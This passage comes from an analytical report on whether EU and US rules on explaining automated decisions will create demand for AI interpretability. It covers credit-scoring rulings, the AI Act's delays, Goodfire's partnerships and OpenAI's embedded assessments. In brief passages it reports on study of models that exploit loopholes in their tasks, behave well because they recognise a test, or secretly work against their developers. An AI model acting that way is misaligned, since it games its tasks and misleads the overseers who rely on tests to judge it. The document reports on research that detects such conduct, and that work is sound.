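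The exemption gives firms a reason to install high-risk systems early and then avoid redesigning them. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 and leaves its design alone can avoid duties that would apply if it installed the same model in January 2028. A lender that finds a fault in an exempt model may hesitate to redesign it for fear of losing the exemption. How long models stay exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining on newer data as a significant change. Public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

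The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. These are supposed to turn phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" into something an engineer can test. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others remain in development. The Commission hasn't yet asked for standards on general-purpose models, whose developers can follow a voluntary code of practice instead.

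A firm that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, so regulators must assume it complies with the matching part of the Act unless they show otherwise. Companies' experts help to write these standards. In Edelman's account of US employment law, judges gradually came to accept measures that employers had invented. The EU has built a formal version of that process, though the Commission can refuse to recognise a standard it considers inadequate. If the transparency standard requires only a document with certain headings, a document with little substance under those headings will meet it.

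Regulators weren't ready either. The Future of Privacy Forum reported in mid-2026 that only five countries had fully notified the Commission of their contact point for supervising AI, and that three more were awaiting final national decisions. In May, the Commission had published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, three months after the final version was due.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus more cosmetic than real and says the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. For vendors of explanation tools, it is mildly encouraging that the duties their customers will face are mostly intact. But vendors have to wait at least 16 months longer for those duties to apply, and they can't yet tell customers which tool will satisfy a regulator.

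### SCHUFA and the missing explanation

When a decision is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects someone, the GDPR gives that person the right to ask for human intervention, contest the decision and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". In its SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) had to decide who owes that information when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

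A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

If that defence had succeeded, nobody would have owed OQ a proper explanation. SCHUFA would have been exempt because it hadn't made a decision. The lender had made one, but couldn't explain the score because it had never seen how SCHUFA calculated it. US lenders also use scores calculated by other companies, but to write a credit notice they must still find out the principal reasons for their own decision.

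The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The duty to explain can therefore fall on the company that built the model and knows how it works. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court treated such decisions as forbidden in principle, even if the person affected doesn't object. A firm can make one only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

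A credit agency can't easily avoid explaining the logic of its score by showing that a bank clerk approves every recommendation, because the bank would still be drawing strongly on the score. But if the bank gives the score little weight, the agency may not have to explain its logic. Agencies therefore have a reason to tell clients in their contracts not to rely on a score alone, whether or not the clients follow that advice.

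### What counts as meaningful information

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what the explanation must contain. The case concerned CK, the Austrian customer described earlier, whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, but the operator had refused her based on an assessment that she could not afford the €10.

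An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the score adequately. The company supplied nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, concluded that it had done enough. CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the judge thought that Dun & Bradstreet should provide at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
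- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different people receive the same value, such as an age band.

The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether its account was true.

In February 2025, the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. The court reasoned that people can't contest a decision or correct their data unless they understand what led to it.

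By that standard, a formula isn't enough on its own. Suppose a company wrote to an applicant that

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.8x₁ − 1.2x₂ − 0.4))

Most applicants couldn't tell from the formula, even if it was accurate, whether their address had mattered. The court also rejected a detailed description of every step, which would be too long to be useful. It suggested that a company might satisfy the law by telling people to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

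The judgment therefore requires an explanation to meet two of the three tests of understanding. The words "actually applied" require fidelity, and the explanation must also help its recipient contest the decision. US notice rules are stricter about fidelity than about helping the recipient act.

Following the court's suggestion would distinguish the two hypothetical credit models from the discussion of Shapley values, which produced identical reasons. Under one, either lower card utilisation or a longer credit history would have got the applicant approved, while under the other the applicant would have needed both. An applicant who learned which was true would know whether paying off a card was enough. But the lender can find this out by changing two inputs and rerunning the model, without knowing how it works internally. The EU's more demanding standard may thus produce better letters without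 creating much demand for interpretability research. The lender also has to choose which of many possible changes to mention, and might pick ones that are easy to explain or that make the refusal look reasonable.

### Trade secrets

Both credit agencies had invoked trade secrets, and Austrian law generally denied people access to data if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU rejected this blanket rule. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, a company can't use business secrecy to withhold the information from the data protection authority or the court, which must weigh both sides' interests. The applicant may then receive less information than the authority or court does.

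This makes a false explanation riskier, because an official who has the formula can compare it with what the company told the applicant. Such an official would probably have noticed that CK's flattering score didn't match her refusal. But somebody has to complain first. OQ filed a complaint in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the court's ruling. CK won her first case in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the court ruled in 2025. Few people will pursue a case for years over a €10 phone contract, so any one bad explanation is still unlikely to lead to an inspection.

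### A new right for borrowers

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries were due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a more specific right. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If a lender's credit check involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene and explain the check, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant can also ask the lender to review the decision. If a lender refuses an application after using automated processing, it must tell the applicant that it did so and that they can ask for a human assessment.

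The directive avoids the GDPR's main limitation because the credit check only has to *involve* automated processing, so a lender can't escape the requirement by having a loan officer sign each refusal. The directive also makes Article 86 less important, since that article applies only where no other EU law provides the same right.

Because applicants have to ask for an explanation, the duty to provide one may cost lenders little. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people a year and 2% of them request an explanation. If each of the 200 requests takes an employee an hour and the employee costs €40 an hour, the bank spends €8,000 a year. It might not buy software if the employee can find out what lowered a score without it. A US lender that refuses as many people and puts reasons in every notice has to produce 10,000 lists, so it has a much stronger incentive to automate them. The EU right could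 therefore give each person who asks a better explanation but create a smaller market for explanation software than the US rule does.

### What firms have produced so far

SCHUFA's and Dun & Bradstreet's replies are the clearest examples of how firms have answered requests under the GDPR. SCHUFA's left out the factors, and Dun & Bradstreet's conflicted with the actual assessment. These replies are probably worse than average, since people rarely sue over a good explanation, and both companies wrote them before the court clarified what it expected. A researcher could measure any improvement by having volunteers request their scores from credit agencies in several countries and comparing the replies with those from before 2025.

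There is little to judge yet for high-risk systems, because providers don't have to complete their technical files until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, only regulators and assessors will see most of the files. Hospitals and banks will see the instructions for use, which could show whether providers treat information that explains an output as "applicable" to complex models or leave that heading blank.

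*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate that compliance will add €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. If a specialist costs €800 a day, that pays for roughly 30 to 50 days of work. The high-risk rules also cover data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security, so only some of those days could go to explanations. That is enough time to run a free explanation package and write up the results, but not for an open-ended study of how a large neural network works. The estimate is a forecast, and firms may actually spend much more or less.

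Buyers may press providers for better information than the law alone would produce. Mills points out that deployers can't pass their own compliance risk to a vendor. The Omnibus also lets regulators fine companies that fail to give a high-risk system's provider the information the Act requires. A bank that builds its credit tool on someone else's model will therefore have more leverage when it asks the supplier how that model works, although the supplier may not know.

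The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, can question companies more closely. Under the Omnibus, it may order them "to provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". This power covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms. The European Parliament and Council also let the office appoint outside experts and fine companies that give misleading answers. Like the NAIC's reviewers, these experts should be better than most inspectors at recognising documents that lack substance. But an "explanation" might be an engineer's account of how the company trained and tested the system. The office has also had these powers for only about four months.

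The postponement could show how much firms want explanations for their own use. European banks had to plan for August 2026 until the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Those buying explanation tools mainly to comply with the AI Act could then put off the purchase, much as US lenders cut back on disparity analysis before the CFPB's rule took effect. But banks had no reason to wait if they wanted the tools to find faults in their credit models. Vendors' European sales from late 2025 to the end of 2026 would help to distinguish these motives, although some banks would have kept buying to meet the GDPR and the new credit directive.

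## What the record predicts for interpretability of large AI models

Some AI companies expect to make money from research on how large models work, partly by selling to banks and other firms that must explain their decisions. But Goodfire, the leading specialist seller, mostly describes other uses. Its partners want to find faults in models, monitor them or learn science from them.

### Amodei's case for a commercial advantage

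Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. In April 2025, he announced in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations for decisions. He gave the example of mortgage lending, where he called the need to explain decisions "literally a legal blocker" to using opaque models.

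US credit law doesn't ban opaque models, and many lenders already use Shapley values to produce the reasons it requires for a refusal. Those reasons are harder to produce for a language model that reads a whole application file, because the lender may not know which passages led to the refusal. The duty to give reasons could therefore keep such a model out of mortgage lending, as Amodei argues. But a lender would pay to remove that obstacle only if the language model earned it more than its existing credit model, and it would gain little if the two predicted defaults equally well.

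Amodei also argues that companies avoid AI in high-stakes work because they can't set firm limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. Interpretability could help by narrowing the range of possible errors. A bank would value that even if no law required it to explain anything, so this argument implies that there would be voluntary demand.

Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In the essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bet on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He opposed requiring companies to inspect their models' internals for now, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred a rule making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. He was therefore not counting on a legal duty to create a market for interpretability soon.

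Anthropic may already profit from a related kind of demand. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win large companies as customers. But these customers may just prefer a careful supplier and never ask how a model reached an answer.

### Money raised and money earned

Three founders started Goodfire in June 2024. It raised $7 million that August, according to Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups, and announced another $50 million in April 2025. In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Anthropic was one of the earlier investors.

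These sums reflect what investors expect Goodfire to be worth, and the February announcement included no revenue figure. Goodfire's early price list suggests that sales through its public service were small. According to Contrary Research, in December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, a tool that let customers examine and adjust the internals of two open models. It charged up to $1.90 per million tokens (word fragments) and limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer using its full allowance all year at the top price would have paid about $50,000. Goodfire would need 3,000 such customers to earn $150 million in a year.

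Goodfire has since put more emphasis on working closely with a few partners, and it may charge them far more. It also has little need to sell much soon. It had just over 40 employees in February 2026, according to Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with two of them. If each cost $500,000 a year, its latest funding round alone would cover payroll for more than seven years, though computing would also use some of the money.

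Other specialists are much smaller. Contrary Research lists Tilde, which raised $8 million and helps developers improve their models; Reticular, which studies models of proteins; and Wisent, which raised at most £500,000 and sells tools for changing a model's behaviour. Contrary Research also estimates the market for explainable AI at about $10 billion in 2025. That category presumably includes much of the software that lenders use for refusal notices and model validation, so the figure is a poor guide to demand for research on models' internals.

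In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for at least four times its February valuation. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) account of the report in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire turned the offer down because it believed it could be worth more without the deal. OpenAI's interest is evidence of demand from an AI laboratory, but the price doesn't show what the explanations alone were worth, because the acquisition would also have brought OpenAI scarce researchers and taken a supplier away from its competitors.

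### What Goodfire's partners wanted

Goodfire's *Customer Stories* lists model design (including monitoring) and scientific discovery as the two main uses for its platform. It doesn't list explaining decisions to regulators or consumers. The projects of Goodfire's partners also fall under those two uses.

| Partner | What Goodfire worked on | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Rakuten, a Japanese internet company | Detecting personal data in messages to AI agents | Monitoring |
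| Arc Institute, a biology non-profit | Finding biological concepts inside a model trained on DNA | Scientific discovery |
| Prima Mente | Finding signs of Alzheimer's disease that a biological model had learned | Scientific discovery |
| Radical AI | Materials science | Scientific discovery |
| OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging a training run | Model repair |

A partnership isn't necessarily a sale. Goodfire may do some of this work for free because it produces publishable research or attracts other customers.

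Rakuten's project is the best documented. Its users sometimes put names, addresses or phone numbers in messages to its AI agents, and the company didn't want to pass these on to the outside firms whose models it used. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector that works in three steps:

1. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's tangled internal activity into recognisable concepts, lists the concepts active at each token.
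3. A classifier uses that list to judge whether the token belongs to a name, address, phone number or email address.

The detector scored 96% on a measure that penalises both missed items and false alarms. The same Llama model scored 51% when asked directly to find the personal data. Larger language models did about as well as the detector but cost 10 to 500 times as much.

Goodfire also tested a smaller model trained specifically for the task, which doesn't depend on interpretability. This model found as many items as the detector when only exact matches counted, and more when partial matches counted. Goodfire acknowledges that such a model is the better choice for some customers. It argues that the detector is more flexible, because a customer can add checks for other kinds of content at almost no extra running cost.

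Rakuten put the detector into use, which shows that a method from interpretability research can be commercially useful. But nobody at Rakuten has to read the list of concepts for the detector to work, so the company would have had much the same reason to want this cheap filter if the concepts had been unreadable. Privacy law may have added to the demand, though it wouldn't have required this method.

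In science, buyers want the understanding itself. Goodfire identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by examining the internals of Prima Mente's model, which was trained on epigenetic data about how cells switch genes on and off. A lender can profit from an accurate credit score without knowing the reasons behind it, but a biologist needs to know which signals the model uses in order to study them in patients. Scientists can also check some of these explanations independently. For example, Goodfire compared the concepts it found in the Arc Institute's DNA model with parts of the genome that biologists had already mapped.

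Model repair falls between these two cases. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, told Latent Space that firms often customise a model for a task and find that it has learned noise from their examples. Goodfire reports that it halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by using information about the model's internals during training. Goodfire's engineers need to know which internal activity accompanies the fault, but customers only see a model that makes fewer mistakes.

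### AI laboratories as buyers

The companies that build large models have more reason to pay for interpretability than most of their customers do. Suppose a training run has a 10% chance of leaving a serious fault in a model, ordinary tests catch 80% of such faults, and a fault that reaches the public costs the company $500 million. If inspecting the model's internals would catch half of the faults that the tests miss, it would remove a 1% chance of that loss, which is worth $5 million per release. With four major releases a year, the company could justify a team of 20 people costing $1 million each in pay and computing. The same inspection would be worth $20,000 to a bank that would lose $2 million from the fault.

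The laboratory can also see the model's internals, whereas many companies use a model over the internet and can't. Rakuten worked around this by running a small open model beside the main one. This works for spotting phone numbers but doesn't reveal why the main model gave an answer. If laboratories do the inspection, most of the spending will go to salaries and computing rather than to explanation software.

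Amodei describes an early trial of this use at Anthropic. One team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. Amodei doesn't report how much sooner those teams found the fault, which a laboratory would need to know before paying for the tools.

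In September 2026, the non-profit AI laboratory Ai2 reported that Goodfire had used Ai2's published post-training materials (those used to shape a finished model's behaviour) to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader improvements from the training. This meets the third test of understanding, that someone changes a model because of an explanation. But outsiders could do the work only because Ai2 publishes its data, and most leading laboratories keep theirs private.

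OpenAI has since opened part of its process to Goodfire. The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff scrambled to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Altman was particularly interested in the research of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI employee now at Goodfire, according to the article *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

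On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire would be one of four outside organisations to examine its models from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

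This is some of the clearest evidence that a company wants to understand a large model for its own purposes, because the talks took place while OpenAI was trying to explain its own failures, and its researchers will use the results. Political pressure may also have played a part, since OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. Goodfire has only just begun, so nobody can yet say whether its work will prevent another breach.

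### Doubts about whether the research can deliver

In an October 2026 post, Cammarata argued that networks are more orderly than they look and that researchers have been misreading them. Cammarata found that one neuron (a single unit of the network) in an early image model responded to both cars and cats because it was responding to a V shape common to both. Researchers had taken such neurons as evidence that networks were hopelessly tangled.

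*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports several objections to the post. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the post gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

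Even by Amodei's figures, most of a model remains unexplored. Anthropic found over 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thinks that even a small one may contain a billion or more. If so, it had identified at most about 3%. Naming a concept is also much easier than knowing how the model uses it. The newest models are even harder to interpret because, as Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* notes, they are very big, have more complex designs, reason over many steps and use outside tools.

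Earlier studies cited by Goodfire found that sparse autoencoders usually did no better at detection tasks than simpler classifiers that read a model's raw internal activity. A Google DeepMind team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025 after negative results. Goodfire replies that those studies mostly used clean, well-labelled data, whereas Rakuten's detector had to be trained on artificial messages and then used on real ones, many of them in Japanese. In that setting, the autoencoder generalised better than the simpler classifiers.

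Goodfire has also published evidence on language models, which *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised one measure of a model's error by only 2.9%, and most neurons had a single identifiable role. Automatically written descriptions of neurons also helped predict when they would respond. testingthewaters regrets that nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether these techniques work on models with unpublished designs, but expects that at least some do.

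How much the gaps matter depends on what the buyer wants. An engineer can find the cause of a known fault while most of the model remains unexplained, but an auditor can't certify that a model has no hidden faults, because one may be in the part that nobody has examined. If Hilton is even roughly right, sellers can offer useful repairs now but can't honestly offer that certification, which regulators and insurers would probably value more.

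### Reasons written by the model itself

A language model can write a fluent explanation of its own decision in seconds, which no credit scorecard could do. This ability could reduce demand for better explanations.

When a language model both refuses an applicant and explains the refusal, the explanation may have little fidelity. It is more text from the same model, and it can sound right without matching whatever led to the refusal. The credit notices that Van den Bulck and colleagues tested were an easier case, because the researchers gave each model a list of reasons that other software had calculated. Amodei compares looking for deceit by questioning a model to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be informative but is very unreliable.

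Rakuten's project gives a more mundane reason for caution. When Llama was asked to find personal data, it did far worse than a detector that read Llama's internal activity. The task was to report on a message rather than on Llama's own reasons, but Llama's answers still missed much of what could be detected from its internal activity.

A lender can check a model's written reason for a decision without looking inside the model. Suppose the model rejects an applicant and gives a short credit history as the reason. The lender changes the history in the file from two years to twelve and runs the application 50 times. If the model still rejects it 48 times, the short history probably wasn't the main reason. This test would catch many false explanations with little effort, and its result is the kind of explanation that the EU's highest court suggested.

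The method becomes harder to use as the input grows. The largest credit models FinRegLab tested had 652 inputs. A 500-word letter has no fixed list of factors and contains 124,750 pairs of words that might matter together. Changing one sentence can also alter the meaning of the next.

Looking inside the model can then help to check a written account of its reasoning. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they saw the concept "Dallas" activate "Texas", which then helped to produce "Austin". But by April 2025 they had found only a small number of such chains, all by hand. A lender that needs 10,000 refusal reasons a year would have to automate this work.

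Cheap text could change a firm's demand for investigation. Suppose a language model cuts the cost of the hollow document in the earlier example of a firm facing inspection from $50,000 to $500. The table shows how much the firm must gain from the knowledge itself before it will pay for the investigation.

| Costs | Inspectors spot 5% of hollow documents | Inspectors spot 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Document $50,000, investigation $400,000 | $340,000 | $250,000 |
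| Document $500, investigation $400,000 | $389,500 | $299,500 |
| Document $500, investigation $100,000 | $89,500 | Nothing |

In the last row, AI has also made real investigations cheaper, which is plausible because Anthropic already uses AI to label the concepts it finds. When inspectors spot half of all hollow documents, the firm chooses a real investigation even if it learns nothing useful, because investigating costs slightly less than risking a fine. The market for real explanations can therefore survive cheap text, provided that research costs also fall and inspectors get better at spotting hollow documents.

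### Outcome testing for models with many uses

Outcome testing was often enough in the cases described so far. Hospitals could see that Epic's second sepsis model was better than its first without knowing how either worked. AI laboratories rely on outcome testing too. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had outside teams test what the model could do, including whether it would deceive people, undermine oversight or help with cyberattacks.

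But a large language model is harder to test than a credit model. A lender can check predictions of default against what borrowers did. A general-purpose model may write software or advise patients, and no set of tests covers everything people will ask of it. Goodfire argues that interpretability could help predict behaviour in situations nobody can reproduce in a test. A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, which a credit scorecard can't do. In June 2026, Goodfire published a method for detecting when a model does this.

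These are good reasons for a laboratory to look inside its models, but they apply less to most of its customers. A bank that uses a language model only to sort complaints can run it on 2,000 old complaints, compare the results with how its staff sorted them, and measure the errors. It doesn't need to know how the model would handle chemistry questions. Outcome testing works better the more narrowly a firm uses a model, so firms with narrower uses should pay less for other ways of checking it.

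### Auditors, insurers and governments

Outside auditors may become a new group of buyers. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

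Such audits might resemble the work of OpenAI's four assessors. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to judge whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire is the only one of the four whose main method is analysing model internals, and its findings go mainly to OpenAI's engineers.

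An auditor could therefore do much of its job with test results, training records and interviews. Whether it pays for interpretability will depend on how much access it gets and whether the tools reveal anything the records don't. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that OpenAI's programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

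The terms give assessors some independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. This makes a report with little substance less likely. However, Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

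Liability insurers, who cover firms against claims for harm, would have a financial reason to care whether an explanation is true. Suppose an insurer covers companies that have, on average, a 2% chance a year of causing a $10 million loss with AI, for an expected annual cost of $200,000 per company. If an inspector could show that one company's risk was 1%, the insurer could cut that company's premium by up to $100,000. The company would pay for an inspection that cost $60,000 but not for one that cost $150,000.

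For that to work, the insurer needs evidence that companies with good inspections make fewer claims, which will take years to collect. Meanwhile, it can limit its exposure more simply by capping what it pays, excluding some uses of AI or requiring human approval. Even years of claims may not reveal the risk that a single fault in a model used by thousands of its customers could produce thousands of claims at once. As with the 1-in-200-year losses in EU insurance rules, ten years without such an event would be weak evidence that the risk is low, so someone would have to examine the model itself. The insurer might get more for its money by inspecting one widely used model than by inspecting each customer's use of it.

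Governments could create demand for interpretability as purchasers, without passing a law. A defence ministry would bear much of the harm if a model failed, so it could refuse to buy one unless the supplier lets its experts examine the internals. But it could easily settle for a written assurance instead, as the Californian hospitals did with their vendors, even though they had good reason to ask for more.

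### Three forecasts

Regulation will create a market for interpretability only if a rule covers large models, requires something that tests and records can't supply, and is enforced by inspectors who can recognise a poor answer. The main rules so far don't meet these conditions. US bank supervisors left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance on models, and Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires documentation that developers can complete without knowing how their models reach an answer.

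The forecast would look much better if the EU's technical standards or the minimum standards for the six US companies included tests of a model's internals. It would also be better supported if sellers' revenue from banks rose as the AI Act's December 2027 deadline approached. If the EU then postponed the deadline again and that revenue fell, as SolasAI's did before the US changed its fair lending rules, the demand would clearly have been derived from the Act.

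Another forecast is that firms will buy the cheapest document that regulators accept. This is the more likely outcome where a law requires reasons for individual decisions but officials rarely check those reasons against the model. US credit notices and medical software labels already came close to this, and language models make such documents even cheaper. If the forecast is right, firms will increasingly let a language model write its own reasons without rerunning any cases, and the price of explanation software will fall towards zero.

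A regulator could test this forecast by giving examiners a mix of reports from real investigations and reports that a language model had invented, then counting how many they identified correctly. If they did little better than chance, firms would have almost no reason to pay for real investigations. If firms bought better tools once examiners began rerunning cases, their earlier use of cheap documents would have been due to weak enforcement, not a lack of useful tools.

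The third forecast is that firms will pay when interpretability improves a product or finds faults that cost them money. The buyer must have access to the model's internals and bear enough of the cost of its faults, and the method must beat cheaper alternatives. AI laboratories meet the first two conditions better than anyone else. The third can be hard to meet. In Rakuten's project, a smaller model trained for the task did at least as well as Goodfire's detector. Insurance also fits this forecast, since Akur8 sells readable pricing models by promising speed and accuracy along with transparency.

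The best evidence for this forecast would be a laboratory delaying a release or retraining a model because researchers found something inside it that ordinary tests had missed. Contract renewals would also be good evidence, especially from customers with no duty to explain anything. OpenAI could provide such evidence within a year. If it keeps Goodfire's researchers after the trial and pays them from its engineering budget, it probably finds their work useful, but if it keeps only the assessors whose reports help it meet its White House commitments, it was probably buying compliance.
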